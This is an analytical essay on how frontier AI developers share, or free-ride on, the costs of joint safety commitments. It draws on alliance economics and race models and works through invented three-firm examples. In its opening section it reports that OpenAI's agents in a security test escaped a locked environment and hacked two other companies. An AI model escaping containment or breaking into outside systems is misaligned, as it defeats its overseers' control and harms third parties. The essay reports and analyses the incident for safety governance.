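# Free-riding and burden-sharing in AI developers' safety commitments

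## What the safety burden is and which companies have agreed to share it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have signed several joint safety commitments. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, let outsiders check the work and, in extreme cases, hold a model back. Keeping these promises takes time and money and reduces sales. Much of the benefit is a lower chance that an AI system causes a disaster, which everyone shares, including competitors who did none of the work.

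In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents in one of its own security tests had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI bore the cost of that pause alone: its researchers lost time, and whatever model the training was meant to produce would arrive later. Its rivals could carry on training, and they were a little safer too, since a catastrophe at one AI company would probably bring regulators and angry customers to all of them. (OpenAI gained as well. No company wants its agents to hack a stranger twice, and that motive may have been enough by itself.)

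A developer's *safety burden* is what it gives up for safety that others also benefit from. This can be money, staff, computing power, time, withheld products or disclosure. A developer is *free-riding* when it benefits from other developers' safety efforts while contributing less than it agreed to, or less than its share by some stated measure. A *coalition* is a group of developers that have made safety commitments together or while relying on one another. Its *dominant party* is the member or outside power whose contribution, market position or authority the others depend on most. *Frontier developers* are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available.

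Economists would call the lower risk of disaster a *public good*. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues' *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* defines this as something that is available to everyone and that one party can use without leaving less for others. It gives a stable climate as an example, and contrasts public goods with *club goods*, such as satellite networks, which also don't run out with use but which their owners can stop people from using. The difference matters for coalitions because members can stop sharing research with a company that doesn't contribute its share, but they can't exclude it from the benefit of a lower risk of disaster.

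Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $100 million and spares each of six developers, itself included, $30 million in expected losses. The six together gain $180 million, so the delay is worthwhile for the group. But the developer that delays is left $70 million worse off, while the other five each gain $30 million for doing nothing. In general, if a measure costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* developers, this problem arises when *c* is more than *b* but less than *n* times *b*. If the delaying developer's own benefit were $120 million, the problem would go away, because that developer would delay whatever the others did. The economist Mancur Olson called actors in that position a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that this might sometimes describe great powers in AI safety.

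### What the burden consists of

Fees to a shared research fund are the easiest cost to count because they are billed. Testing costs are nearly as easy to count, since outside evaluators charge for their work, staff draw salaries, and computing time has a market price. Security spending also appears in a budget, but only part of it belongs to the safety burden. Securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) protects them from both terrorists and competitors, and a developer would pay for a fair amount of protection from competitors anyway.

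The cost of delaying or withholding a release is hard to measure because it is lost revenue, which nobody observes. For a delay, that revenue also depends on what rivals released in the meantime. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withheld its Mythos model from general release and restricted it to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had just added another 150 organisations to the group. The burden is the sales Anthropic might have made to everybody else, less whatever it earned from the partners. Anthropic has better data than outsiders, but it too can only estimate that figure.

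Disclosure is a burden even though it has no obvious price. When a company publishes what its model can do and how its safeguards failed, competitors can learn from it, and regulators or plaintiffs can later use it against the company. Companies plainly take this burden seriously, since the safety commitments that a group of them made in Seoul in 2024 allow a signatory to withhold information from the public if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

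Any comparison that counts only dollars will overstate the contribution of a company that spends money on safety and understate that of one that keeps a product off the market. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, and a company that spends heavily on it may be giving up very little.

### Breaking a promise, promising little and staying out

People accuse AI companies of "not doing their part" for quite different reasons, and the Seoul commitments help separate them. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to name thresholds, the levels of danger at which the company would consider a model's risk intolerable unless the company could reduce it.

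A signatory that published nothing by the deadline broke its promise. But the commitments let each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others. A company that published on time could therefore promise little, by choosing thresholds that none of its models was ever likely to reach, and still keep its promise in full. A developer that never signed has broken no promise either, however much it benefits from the care that signatories take.

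Only the first of these companies has failed to meet a standard it accepted. To call either of the others a free-rider, a critic has to choose a way to measure its fair share, and that choice can determine whether the company counts as one. For example, a company with a third of the industry's revenue, a tenth of its computing power and no model near the frontier could have a large fair share or almost none, depending on the measure.

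### The joint arrangements

The first large joint promises came through the Biden administration. According to The White House (2024), 15 companies made voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, which brought in companies from more countries, including France's Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. In the most demanding sentence in any of these texts, the Seoul signatories agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot bring its risks below their thresholds.

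The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies, followed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The newest arrangement is the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed it, along with six governments and four non-profit organisations.

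| Arrangement | Company members | What members undertake | Shares of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | Safety testing before release, protection of model weights, sharing of information about risks | None assigned |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Founders Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Fees, expertise, part in joint workshops, published safety guidelines | Members pay fees; no public formula on its mission or membership pages |
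| Seoul commitments, 2024 | More than a dozen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai | A published safety framework with risk thresholds; no deployment if risks stay above them | None assigned; each company sets its own thresholds |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (for xAI) | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None assigned; each company has the same four duties |
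| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia | Public reports on capabilities and risks, access for independent evaluators, a means of shutting systems down | Divided between developers and governments, not between companies |

None of these arrangements specifies how much of the burden each company should take on relative to the others. The Accord comes close to a flat rule because every signatory takes on the same four layers of control, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Companies could therefore hire auditors who differ in how strict they are.

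The Paris Call assigns different duties to developers and governments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers are to open their models to qualified outside experts, while governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Call does not divide duties among the developers themselves. The official text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), refers to a "common responsibility", which each party can easily leave to the others. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported on the declaration. Google and Meta had signed the Accord six weeks earlier, so "never joined"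 describes only a company's position in a particular arrangement.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Forum is the only arrangement in the table with a standing organisation and a regular income. It began in 2023 with four companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Information Today's *The Frontier Model Forum espouses safe and responsible development of AI models*. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups, but it does not lobby. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*.

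Members pay fees and in return get a place to compare methods. The Forum uses their technical and operational expertise to identify good practice, support research and share information about safety and security, particularly on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Some of this is a club good, since members could in principle exclude non-payers from a workshop. But the Forum's mandate also includes sharing information with governments, academics and civil society, and companies that aren't members can read any safety method it publishes.

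The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires candidates to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these models broadly, as any that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Candidates must also provide evidence of safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and commit to joining the Forum's activities and helping fund its safety work for at least three years.

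That three-year pledge is the closest thing to a burden-sharing rule in any of the five arrangements. It sets a minimum period but no public amount. The membership page lists conditions for joining the Forum, but no conditions for remaining a member and no rule on expulsion. The Forum's bylaws may well include an expulsion rule, but unless it appears on the membership page, customers and governments have little indication of what would happen to a member that stopped contributing.

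### Why no single party dominates

In some coalitions, one member is so much stronger than the rest that its choices largely determine what the group achieves. No AI developer holds that position, though several are candidates for it.

The laboratory with the best model can set an example and embarrass the others, but it cannot order them to do anything, and the leading companies have acted as if they know this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body modelled on the regulator that oversees American brokers. The three hoped to launch it without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its membership remained unsettled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*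 (李, 2026) reports that Meta and many developers of open models were expected to fall outside its first round of assessments.

Suppliers could in theory make good safety practice a condition of sale. Frontier developers need enormous numbers of chips, many of them from Nvidia, and several rent computing from cloud companies. But a supplier that set such a condition would lose revenue, and the buyer might go elsewhere. Nvidia has had influence, but in the opposite direction. 李 reports that a White House plan for a joint public and private regulator stalled after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed it. Google and Microsoft, two of the large cloud companies, also develop AI models themselves, so a threat from either to cut off a careless customer would look a lot like a threat to cut off a rival.

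The US government has the strongest claim because it is the only candidate that can turn a promise into law for American companies. So far it has mostly declined to do so. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, ordered in June, for officials to examine frontier models before release, followed by an Accord that the president called "self-policing". The government also has no direct authority over foreign developers such as Zhipu.ai and Mistral AI.

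*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) describes itself as a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, though Axios put the number of signatories at more than 1,200. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They say that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They do not promise to slow anything themselves, and the statement does not bind their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools without waiting for the US government.

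Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. That seems roughly right for a long, general slowdown, but less so for smaller sacrifices. OpenAI paused its training after the July breach and Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, both without an agreement that bound rivals to do the same. The signatories also describe pressure on their own employers, who have an interest in being seen as willing but unable to slow down. Their testimony is useful because they see the decisions from inside, but it cannot establish how large the pressure is or what would relieve it.

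Little research directly examines whether one AI developer can push another into doing more for safety. Blomquist and colleagues explain why companies may underinvest in safety and propose a research agenda, but their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how, for example, Google responds when Anthropic changes its safety spending. Better measurements come from groups whose members have argued over shares for much longer, especially military alliances, and from laboratory games in which the experimenter knows exactly what each player contributed.

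## Why some members contribute less than others

In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg, a fellow member of NATO, spent 1.7 percent. The gap was puzzling because the European members were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone, which should have made them more willing to pay. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, looked for the explanation in each country's own interests, whereas some commentators attributed such gaps to American virtue or irresponsible allies.

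### The alliance model

A country outside any alliance buys defence until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. When it joins an alliance, its allies' forces also protect it for free. This has the same effect as raising its income by the amount its allies spend, and countries rarely put all of an increase in income into defence. The country therefore cuts its own military budget and spends the savings on something else. Its allies respond to its spending in the same way, and the budgets settle where no country wants to change its own, given what the others spend.

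At that point, each member that pays values one more unit of defence at what it would cost. But the unit would also protect the other members, so its total value to all members is more than its cost. The alliance therefore buys too little defence, even if its members agree completely about the enemy.

To show why the largest member pays more than its share, Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two countries that are alike except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income of Little Atlantis. Suppose Big Atlantis also buys twice as much defence. An extra unit would cost both countries the same, but it would be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it would protect twice as many people there. So either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, and Big Atlantis will end up paying more than two thirds of the total.

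"Larger" here means whichever member values the shared good more. That is usually the richer one, but it could be a poorer country on the enemy's border. The pattern can also disappear in an emergency, when a country may want so much defence that it doesn't cut back as its allies do more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised.

### The NATO and United Nations figures

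The model predicts that richer members will give a larger percentage of their income, not just more money. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this with rank correlations. A value of 1 means the richest country gives the largest percentage, the second richest gives the second largest, and so on. Zero means no relation, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed.

| Contribution | Year | Countries | Rank correlation with size of economy |
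|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members' defence budgets, as a share of national product | 1964 | 14 | 0.49 |
| Payments to the United Nations, as a share of each member's quota | 1961 | 97 | 0.40 |
| Foreign aid, as a share of national product | 1962 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Payments for NATO's common infrastructure, relative to national income | 1960 | 14 | −0.54 |

The foreign aid result falls just short of statistical significance, though a different set of data for 1960 gave 0.77. The NATO defence result is significant at the 5 percent level, but it covers only fourteen countries, and some of them fit badly. Portugal had the second smallest economy and the second highest defence share, 7.7 percent, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. Defence budgets include such spending, and a superpower with commitments around the world might have a large defence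 budget whatever its allies did.

The infrastructure figures are more persuasive because they show how the same countries behaved under a different payment rule. NATO's members negotiated fixed percentages for common supply depots, pipelines and similar facilities. An ally therefore paid only its percentage of the cost of another pipeline, but the full cost of another division for its army. In 1960 the United States had about 63 percent of the members' combined income and accounted for 74 percent of their military spending, but it paid only 37 percent of the infrastructure bill. Another possible reason for the difference is that the facilities all stood in continental Europe and eventually became the host country's property, so some smaller members were partly buying things for themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge this, and their figures can't separate the two effects.

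Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that if small members pay little because paying more isn't in their interest, lecturing them about fairness will cause resentment and won't raise much money. Olson and Zeckhauser would rather change who pays for each additional unit of the shared good.

### An example with three firms

The following invented numbers show how the model would work among AI developers. Firms A, B and C all benefit from total safety, *S*, which is the sum of their contributions. They value it at 10 ln *S*, 4 ln *S* and 2 ln *S* respectively. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Each unit costs the firm that contributes it 1.

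One more unit is worth 10/*S* to A, so A keeps paying until *S* reaches 10. Another unit is then worth only 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C, so neither pays anything. Another unit is worth 16/*S* to the three together, so the efficient total is 16. A gets 62.5 percent of the benefit and pays the entire cost. The zeros for B and C are extreme because the formula leaves out how income affects what a firm wants. When Olson and Zeckhauser include that effect, small members can pay something, but still less than their share.

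Whether the firms can agree to go from 10 to 16 depends on which units they split. If they divide the whole bill of 16 in proportion to benefit, B pays 4 for an improvement worth 1.9 to it, and does better by refusing. C would refuse too. But suppose A goes on paying for the first 10 units and the firms divide only the next six:

| Firm | Level it would buy alone | Payment for the six extra units | Value of the six extra units | Net gain |
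|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.75 | 4.70 | 0.95 |
| B | 4 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 0.38 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.19 |

Everyone gains. A still pays 86 percent of the total, which its managers might well think unfair, but B and C have a reason to sign. (They also have a reason to cheat afterwards, and the agreement would need some penalty for that.)

### When the lowest contribution sets the level

In the example so far, a unit of safety does the same good no matter which member provides it. With a *weakest-link good*, however, the member that contributes least sets the level for everyone. Villages behind a sea wall, for instance, are protected only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

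With the same three firms and the same values, *S* could instead be the smallest of their three contributions. C will then match the others up to 2 and no further, because each unit beyond that costs it 1 and is worth less than 1. Any common level up to 2 is therefore stable, including some very low ones. If all three firms contribute 1, for example, none of them gains by raising its contribution alone. If A raises its contribution to 10 while C stays at 2, *S* is still 2 and A has wasted eight units.

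If all three move from 2 to 4, then after paying for the extra effort, A gains about 4.9 and B about 0.8, while C loses about 0.6. A would do better to pay C a little over 0.6 to join than to spend anything more on its own safety. Instead of cash, A could lend C security engineers or give it testing tools, which C would find harder to divert to other uses. Still, A would be helping a competitor, and its shareholders might need to be persuaded.

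Developers' contributions to safety research roughly add up, and a method that one developer publishes can protect the users of another that contributed nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites these spillovers and high upfront costs as reasons to expect too little safety research. As one remedy, it considers legally requiring AI developers to insure themselves through a mutual company that they own together. If that company funded safety research, all of them would be paying for it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) instead proposes voluntary collaboration on safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

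Protection of model weights is closer to a weakest-link good. A thief who wants a powerful model can target the developer with the worst security, so the other developers' precautions don't help. This holds only among developers whose models are about equally capable. If one developer's best model is two years behind, its theft matters less, and a leading developer's security is worth paying for whatever the lagging developer does.

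A rival's accident falls somewhere in between. Suppose that each of three developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a combined risk of about 6 percent. One developer can lower the total by removing its own 2 percent, but no amount of extra care on its part will reduce the other 4. A small, reckless developer may therefore matter more to the group than a large one that is already careful. Because Olson and Zeckhauser's evidence comes from goods for which members' contributions largely add up, it is a reasonable guide to who will fund shared research but a poor guide to who will let a model be stolen.

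### What a company gains from its own safety work

Portugal's soldiers in Angola served Portuguese purposes, but they may also have added to NATO's strength. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that private benefits of this kind reduce the shortfall and the imbalance between members. They add that an alliance whose members distrust one another may be better armed than a harmonious one, because each member keeps some forces to guard against its allies.

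AI developers have private reasons to be careful too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes the main ones. Customers may pay more for a product they believe is safe. An accident can damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits or stricter rules. Employees also care about what their systems do to people, which helps careful companies recruit. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that many still care.

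In the three-firm example, with A paying for ten units, an eleventh would bring C a shared benefit of about 0.2 at a cost of 1. If that unit also won C customers worth more than 0.8, C would pay for it without any pressure from A. A might then cut back a little, because it cares only about the total. To turn a free-rider into a contributor, private benefits only have to cover the part of the cost of safety that the shared benefit doesn't.

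Market incentives and liability work badly for the worst risks. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate for themselves. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, they won't pay extra for it. Many harms also fall on people who never bought the product. Liability is limited too, because a court can't collect more than a company and its insurers can pay. So a developer has a good commercial reason to stop its chatbot leaking a customer's files, but a much weaker one to prevent a rare catastrophe.

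Askell and colleagues rely on the general economics of product safety, and they wrote when AI companies' sales were far smaller than they are now. They do not show how much more a bank or a hospital would pay for a safer model.

### What competition adds

Olson and Zeckhauser note that a firm's competitors gain if it goes bankrupt, whereas a country usually loses if an ally falls to the enemy. Unlike NATO's members, AI developers are in both positions, because a developer that delays a release for safety helps protect other companies but can lose customers to them.

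Askell and colleagues treat this as a game between two companies. Each can cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

| Condition | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks the other will probably cooperate | Probability *p* |
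| Shared upside | A company gains a lot if both cooperate | *a* = 6 |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates and the other defects | *b* = 0 |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by defecting when the other cooperates | *c* = 8 |
| Shared downside | A company does badly if both defect | *d* = 2 |

A company cooperates if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. With the starting values, defecting yields 2 more whatever the other company does, so a company defects even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. If a tougher liability law cuts *c* from 8 to 5, a company does better by cooperating when it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If customers also reward the careful company when its rival defects, so that *b* rises from 0 to 1, that threshold falls to one-half. Meetings between the two companies' safety teams might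 well build trust, but they can't change the outcome until the payoffs change.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves out a good deal. Real companies can cooperate partially, and they interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. Being first may also be worth less than developers think, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

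In a 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor chooses how safe to be, being safer means being slower, and the fastest wins. When one competitor cuts safety, the others have a reason to follow. *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, models a race without free-riding. Only the player that skips precautions is in danger, so a careful rival falls behind but faces no extra risk.

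In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates free-riding on a shared risk from the race for a commercial prize. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to put into making their AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the future profits of all three. If none occurs, one of them wins the prize, and arriving early improves a developer's odds. A year's head start over two rivals who are level with each other raises its chance of winning from a third to 55 percent.

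Gan then works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which for small values is roughly the probability of catastrophe in percent. Under a rule that bound all three, the developers would accept any month that cut the hazard by at least 0.25 percent, because that is what they lose by receiving their profits later. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires three times as much, 0.75 percent. It also gives up some of its chance at the prize by waiting, which brings the requirement to about 8.3 percent. In general the threshold is

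*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage of arriving early, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term covers impatience and free-riding, and the second covers the race for the prize.

| Case in Gan's model | Share of computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding and a race for the prize | 50% | 75% |
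| Race for the prize only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Free-riding only | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all three developers | 0.06% | 6% |

The two forces together do far more damage than either alone, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates has much less reason to hold back from pursuing the prize. Restraint by one developer achieves fairly little. If it slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

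These figures are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, which partly explains why the prize matters so much. When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead, a racing developer's threshold is about 7 times the common rule's, compared with 33 times in the main case.

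The model also fixes the share each developer spends on safety. When Gan raises that share from 5 to 25 percent for all three, they respond by racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. A coalition that checked its members' safety budgets but not their speed could miss this increase in racing.

In Olson and Zeckhauser's account, small members contribute little because they have less at stake. Limited experimental evidence suggests a developer may also contribute little because it is losing the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and participants' choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. But the participants were playing a simplified game, and a company's board has lawyers, customers and much more time to think.

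### When members disagree about the danger

In Gan's model, all developers face the same known danger. Olson and Zeckhauser instead allow one country to worry more about the enemy than another, and they predict that the more worried country will contribute more. But their model doesn't distinguish between a member that contributes little because it has little to lose and one that has plenty to lose but doesn't believe it will.

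In the three-firm example, suppose that C values safety at only 2 ln *S* because it thinks the danger is a fifth as large as A does, and that good evidence then persuades it to agree with A. If the firms' contributions to safety add together, the total stays at 10. A and C can now divide those 10 units between them, but neither wants to provide an eleventh, even though the efficient total has risen from 16 to 24. If safety is a weakest-link good, the highest stable level rises from 2 to 4, with B now setting the limit. Evidence about the danger therefore helps most when the least careful developer determines the level of safety for all of them.

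Developers can disagree widely about the risk from AI. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent for development at full speed, a 25 percent estimate of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5 and 10 percent. These estimates don't all describe the same event, but two well-informed executives could easily hold views that far apart.

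Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how much firms' restraint can depend on the estimated danger of racing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A single number, the effective hazard, summarises the danger of racing. In one numerical example, safety knowledge improves at half a firm's top speed. Lasting restraint by both firms is unstable when the effective hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, restraint is stable and all-out racing isn't. Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out.

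In this model, both firms know the hazard. Suppose instead that one firm estimates it at 1.2 and the other at 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse that case, but their assumptions suggest that the less worried firm would expect to earn more by racing than under permanent joint restraint, whatever its rival does. Because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, the worried firm's restraint would stop protecting anyone once its rival had overtaken it. Askell and colleagues expect mistrust to make this worse, because a cautious company that sees its rival is unlikely to reciprocate has less reason to restrain itself first.

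Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company contributes little because it doubts the danger or because it is free-riding. When the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia opposed a joint public and private regulator for AI, they may have thought the danger small, or they may have expected their companies to bear too much of the cost. A company that wants others to carry the burden has an incentive to say it sees little danger, so its response to new evidence is more informative than its statements. If another developer shares alarming test results and the company still does nothing, its doubts become harder to believe.

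## When a threat to do less makes partners do more

In the three-firm example, A would like B to add 4 units of safety and C to add 2, on top of the 10 that A already pays for, but B and C each do better by refusing. A could announce that it will stop paying unless both accept. B then has to work out what A would really do.

### The parts of a demand

A complete demand includes the share the partner should contribute, a threat in case it refuses, and an assurance in case it agrees. Public appeals to AI companies often lack at least one of these. "Everyone must do more for safety" specifies no share, so a company can't tell when it has done enough. "Do more or we will stop" includes no assurance that the speaker will continue if the listener does more.

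It is easy to state each member's share when the members are alike. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, imagines four farmers who each graze four sheep on a common that can feed only twelve. Each farmer gives up one sheep, since nobody can credibly argue for keeping four while a neighbour keeps two. In a second example, the common is also overgrazed, but one farmer has three sheep, one has six, one raises a larger breed, and one gives rides on an elephant. Each farmer has a principle that spares his own animals, so they never agree and the common collapses.

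AI developers are more like the farmers on the other common. Nvidia would carry more of the burden than Anthropic if shares were based on revenue, but less if they were based on how dangerous each company's models are. The company making the demand is as tempted as the others to pick the measure that suits it.

### How believable the threat has to be

The table gives what each firm ends up with, after subtracting its own payment, in the outcomes that matter to A's demand.

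| Outcome | Total safety | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 10 alone | 10 | 13.0 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| All accept and pay 10, 4 and 2 | 16 | 17.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| A stays out for good and B pays 4 | 4 | 13.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| B pays 4, then A returns and adds 6 | 10 | 17.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| B and C pay 6, then A pays only 4 | 10 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 |

A's threat to stay out for good sounds plausible because A would get 13.9 that way, compared with 13.0 if it contributed the full 10 alone. But once B has contributed 4, A can raise its own result from 13.9 to 17.0 by bringing the total up to 10. B can work this out too, so it has reason to doubt that A would stay out. B might even withhold its 4 and wait for A to come back.

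B doesn't have to be certain of the threat to give in, though. Suppose that after a refusal A will either pay 10 alone as before or withdraw for good, and that B puts the probability of withdrawal at *q*. B accepts if 7.1 is greater than 9.2(1 − *q*) + 1.5*q*, which is true when *q* is above about 28 percent. In general, the threat has to be at least this likely:

(*F* − *K*) / (*F* − *W*)

Here *F* is what B gets by free-riding successfully, *K* what it gets by complying, and *W* what it gets if A withdraws. Making withdrawal more painful for B lowers *W*, so a smaller chance of withdrawal is enough to make B comply. If withdrawal would leave B with −4 instead of 1.5, a 16 percent chance would be enough. Blankenship (2025), in *Achieving burden-sharing*, reaches the same view about military allies without using a formal model. He thinks the harm from carrying out a threat matters more than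 the threat's credibility, because even a small chance of abandonment frightens a country that shares a land border with a much stronger enemy.

C is less likely than B to give in to A's threat to withdraw. If A withdraws, B still buys 4 units and C benefits without buying any, so C gives in only if it thinks A is at least 58 percent likely to withdraw. If B would also withdraw, leaving C to buy 2 units for itself, that threshold drops to about 20 percent. A should therefore settle with B before it presses C.

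A can also ask B for only 3 units and supply the missing one itself. B then gives in if it sees about a 15 percent chance that A will carry out its threat, and it agrees to anything below 1.9 units without a threat. Nearly fifty years after he and Olson studied NATO, Zeckhauser remarked in passing that pressure from the biggest member works better when the sums are small and a plea for everyone to pitch in can carry more relative weight. He didn't test this, but it fits the example. If B's managers valued being fair at 1.2, that would be enough for B to agree to 3 units, but it would fall well short for 4.

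The threat is dangerous to the group even if it usually works. Agreement raises the three firms' combined result by 1.5, while a withdrawal that A carries out lowers it by 8.7, because total safety drops from 10 to 4. The demand would have to succeed about 85 percent of the time for the group to gain on average. But A does slightly better by withdrawing than by contributing alone, so it may be more willing to take that risk than the others would like.

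### Why the partner needs an assurance

Suppose B and C give in and contribute their combined 6 units. A wants a total of 10 for itself, so it now needs to provide only 4. It ends up with 19.0 if it cuts its share to 4, compared with 17.7 if it keeps its word and contributes 10. If A cuts its share, B will have contributed 4 units and received no more safety than it used to get from A without contributing.

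If B expects this, complying is worth only 5.2 to it, and it will accept only if it thinks withdrawal is at least 52 percent likely. Doubts about A's good faith have nearly doubled that threshold. A could respond with a more frightening threat, but a promise that B could enforce would be better for everyone.

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book about pressure on countries with nuclear weapons programmes, argues that governments neglect to assure targets that they won't be punished if they comply. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how scholars count. A target may expect to suffer even if it complies, because the country making the threat has other demands, because somebody else may punish it anyway, or because its concession will reveal something that invites a new threat. To address these worries, a government can tie each penalty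 to one demand, control allies who might spoil the deal, and tell the target what the government already knows.

An AI company asked to give its failed safety tests to an outside evaluator could worry that the companies asking might want more next year, that a regulator might act on the results, and that the tests might reveal a weakness nobody outside the company had suspected.

The book's cases are South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. None of them was an ally of the countries that threatened it, so the success rates probably don't apply to a coalition. Libya's case also shows that accepting an assurance can be risky. Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Qaddafi in 2003 that he could safely give up his weapons programme, and eight years later their air forces helped to topple him.

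*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe, so strong states need a reputation for restraint. Its evidence is a survey of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, and a company's board may well reason differently. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a weak target may refuse a strong state's demand because giving in would damage the target's reputation. He suggests that the strong state compensate by demanding less or offering side payments.

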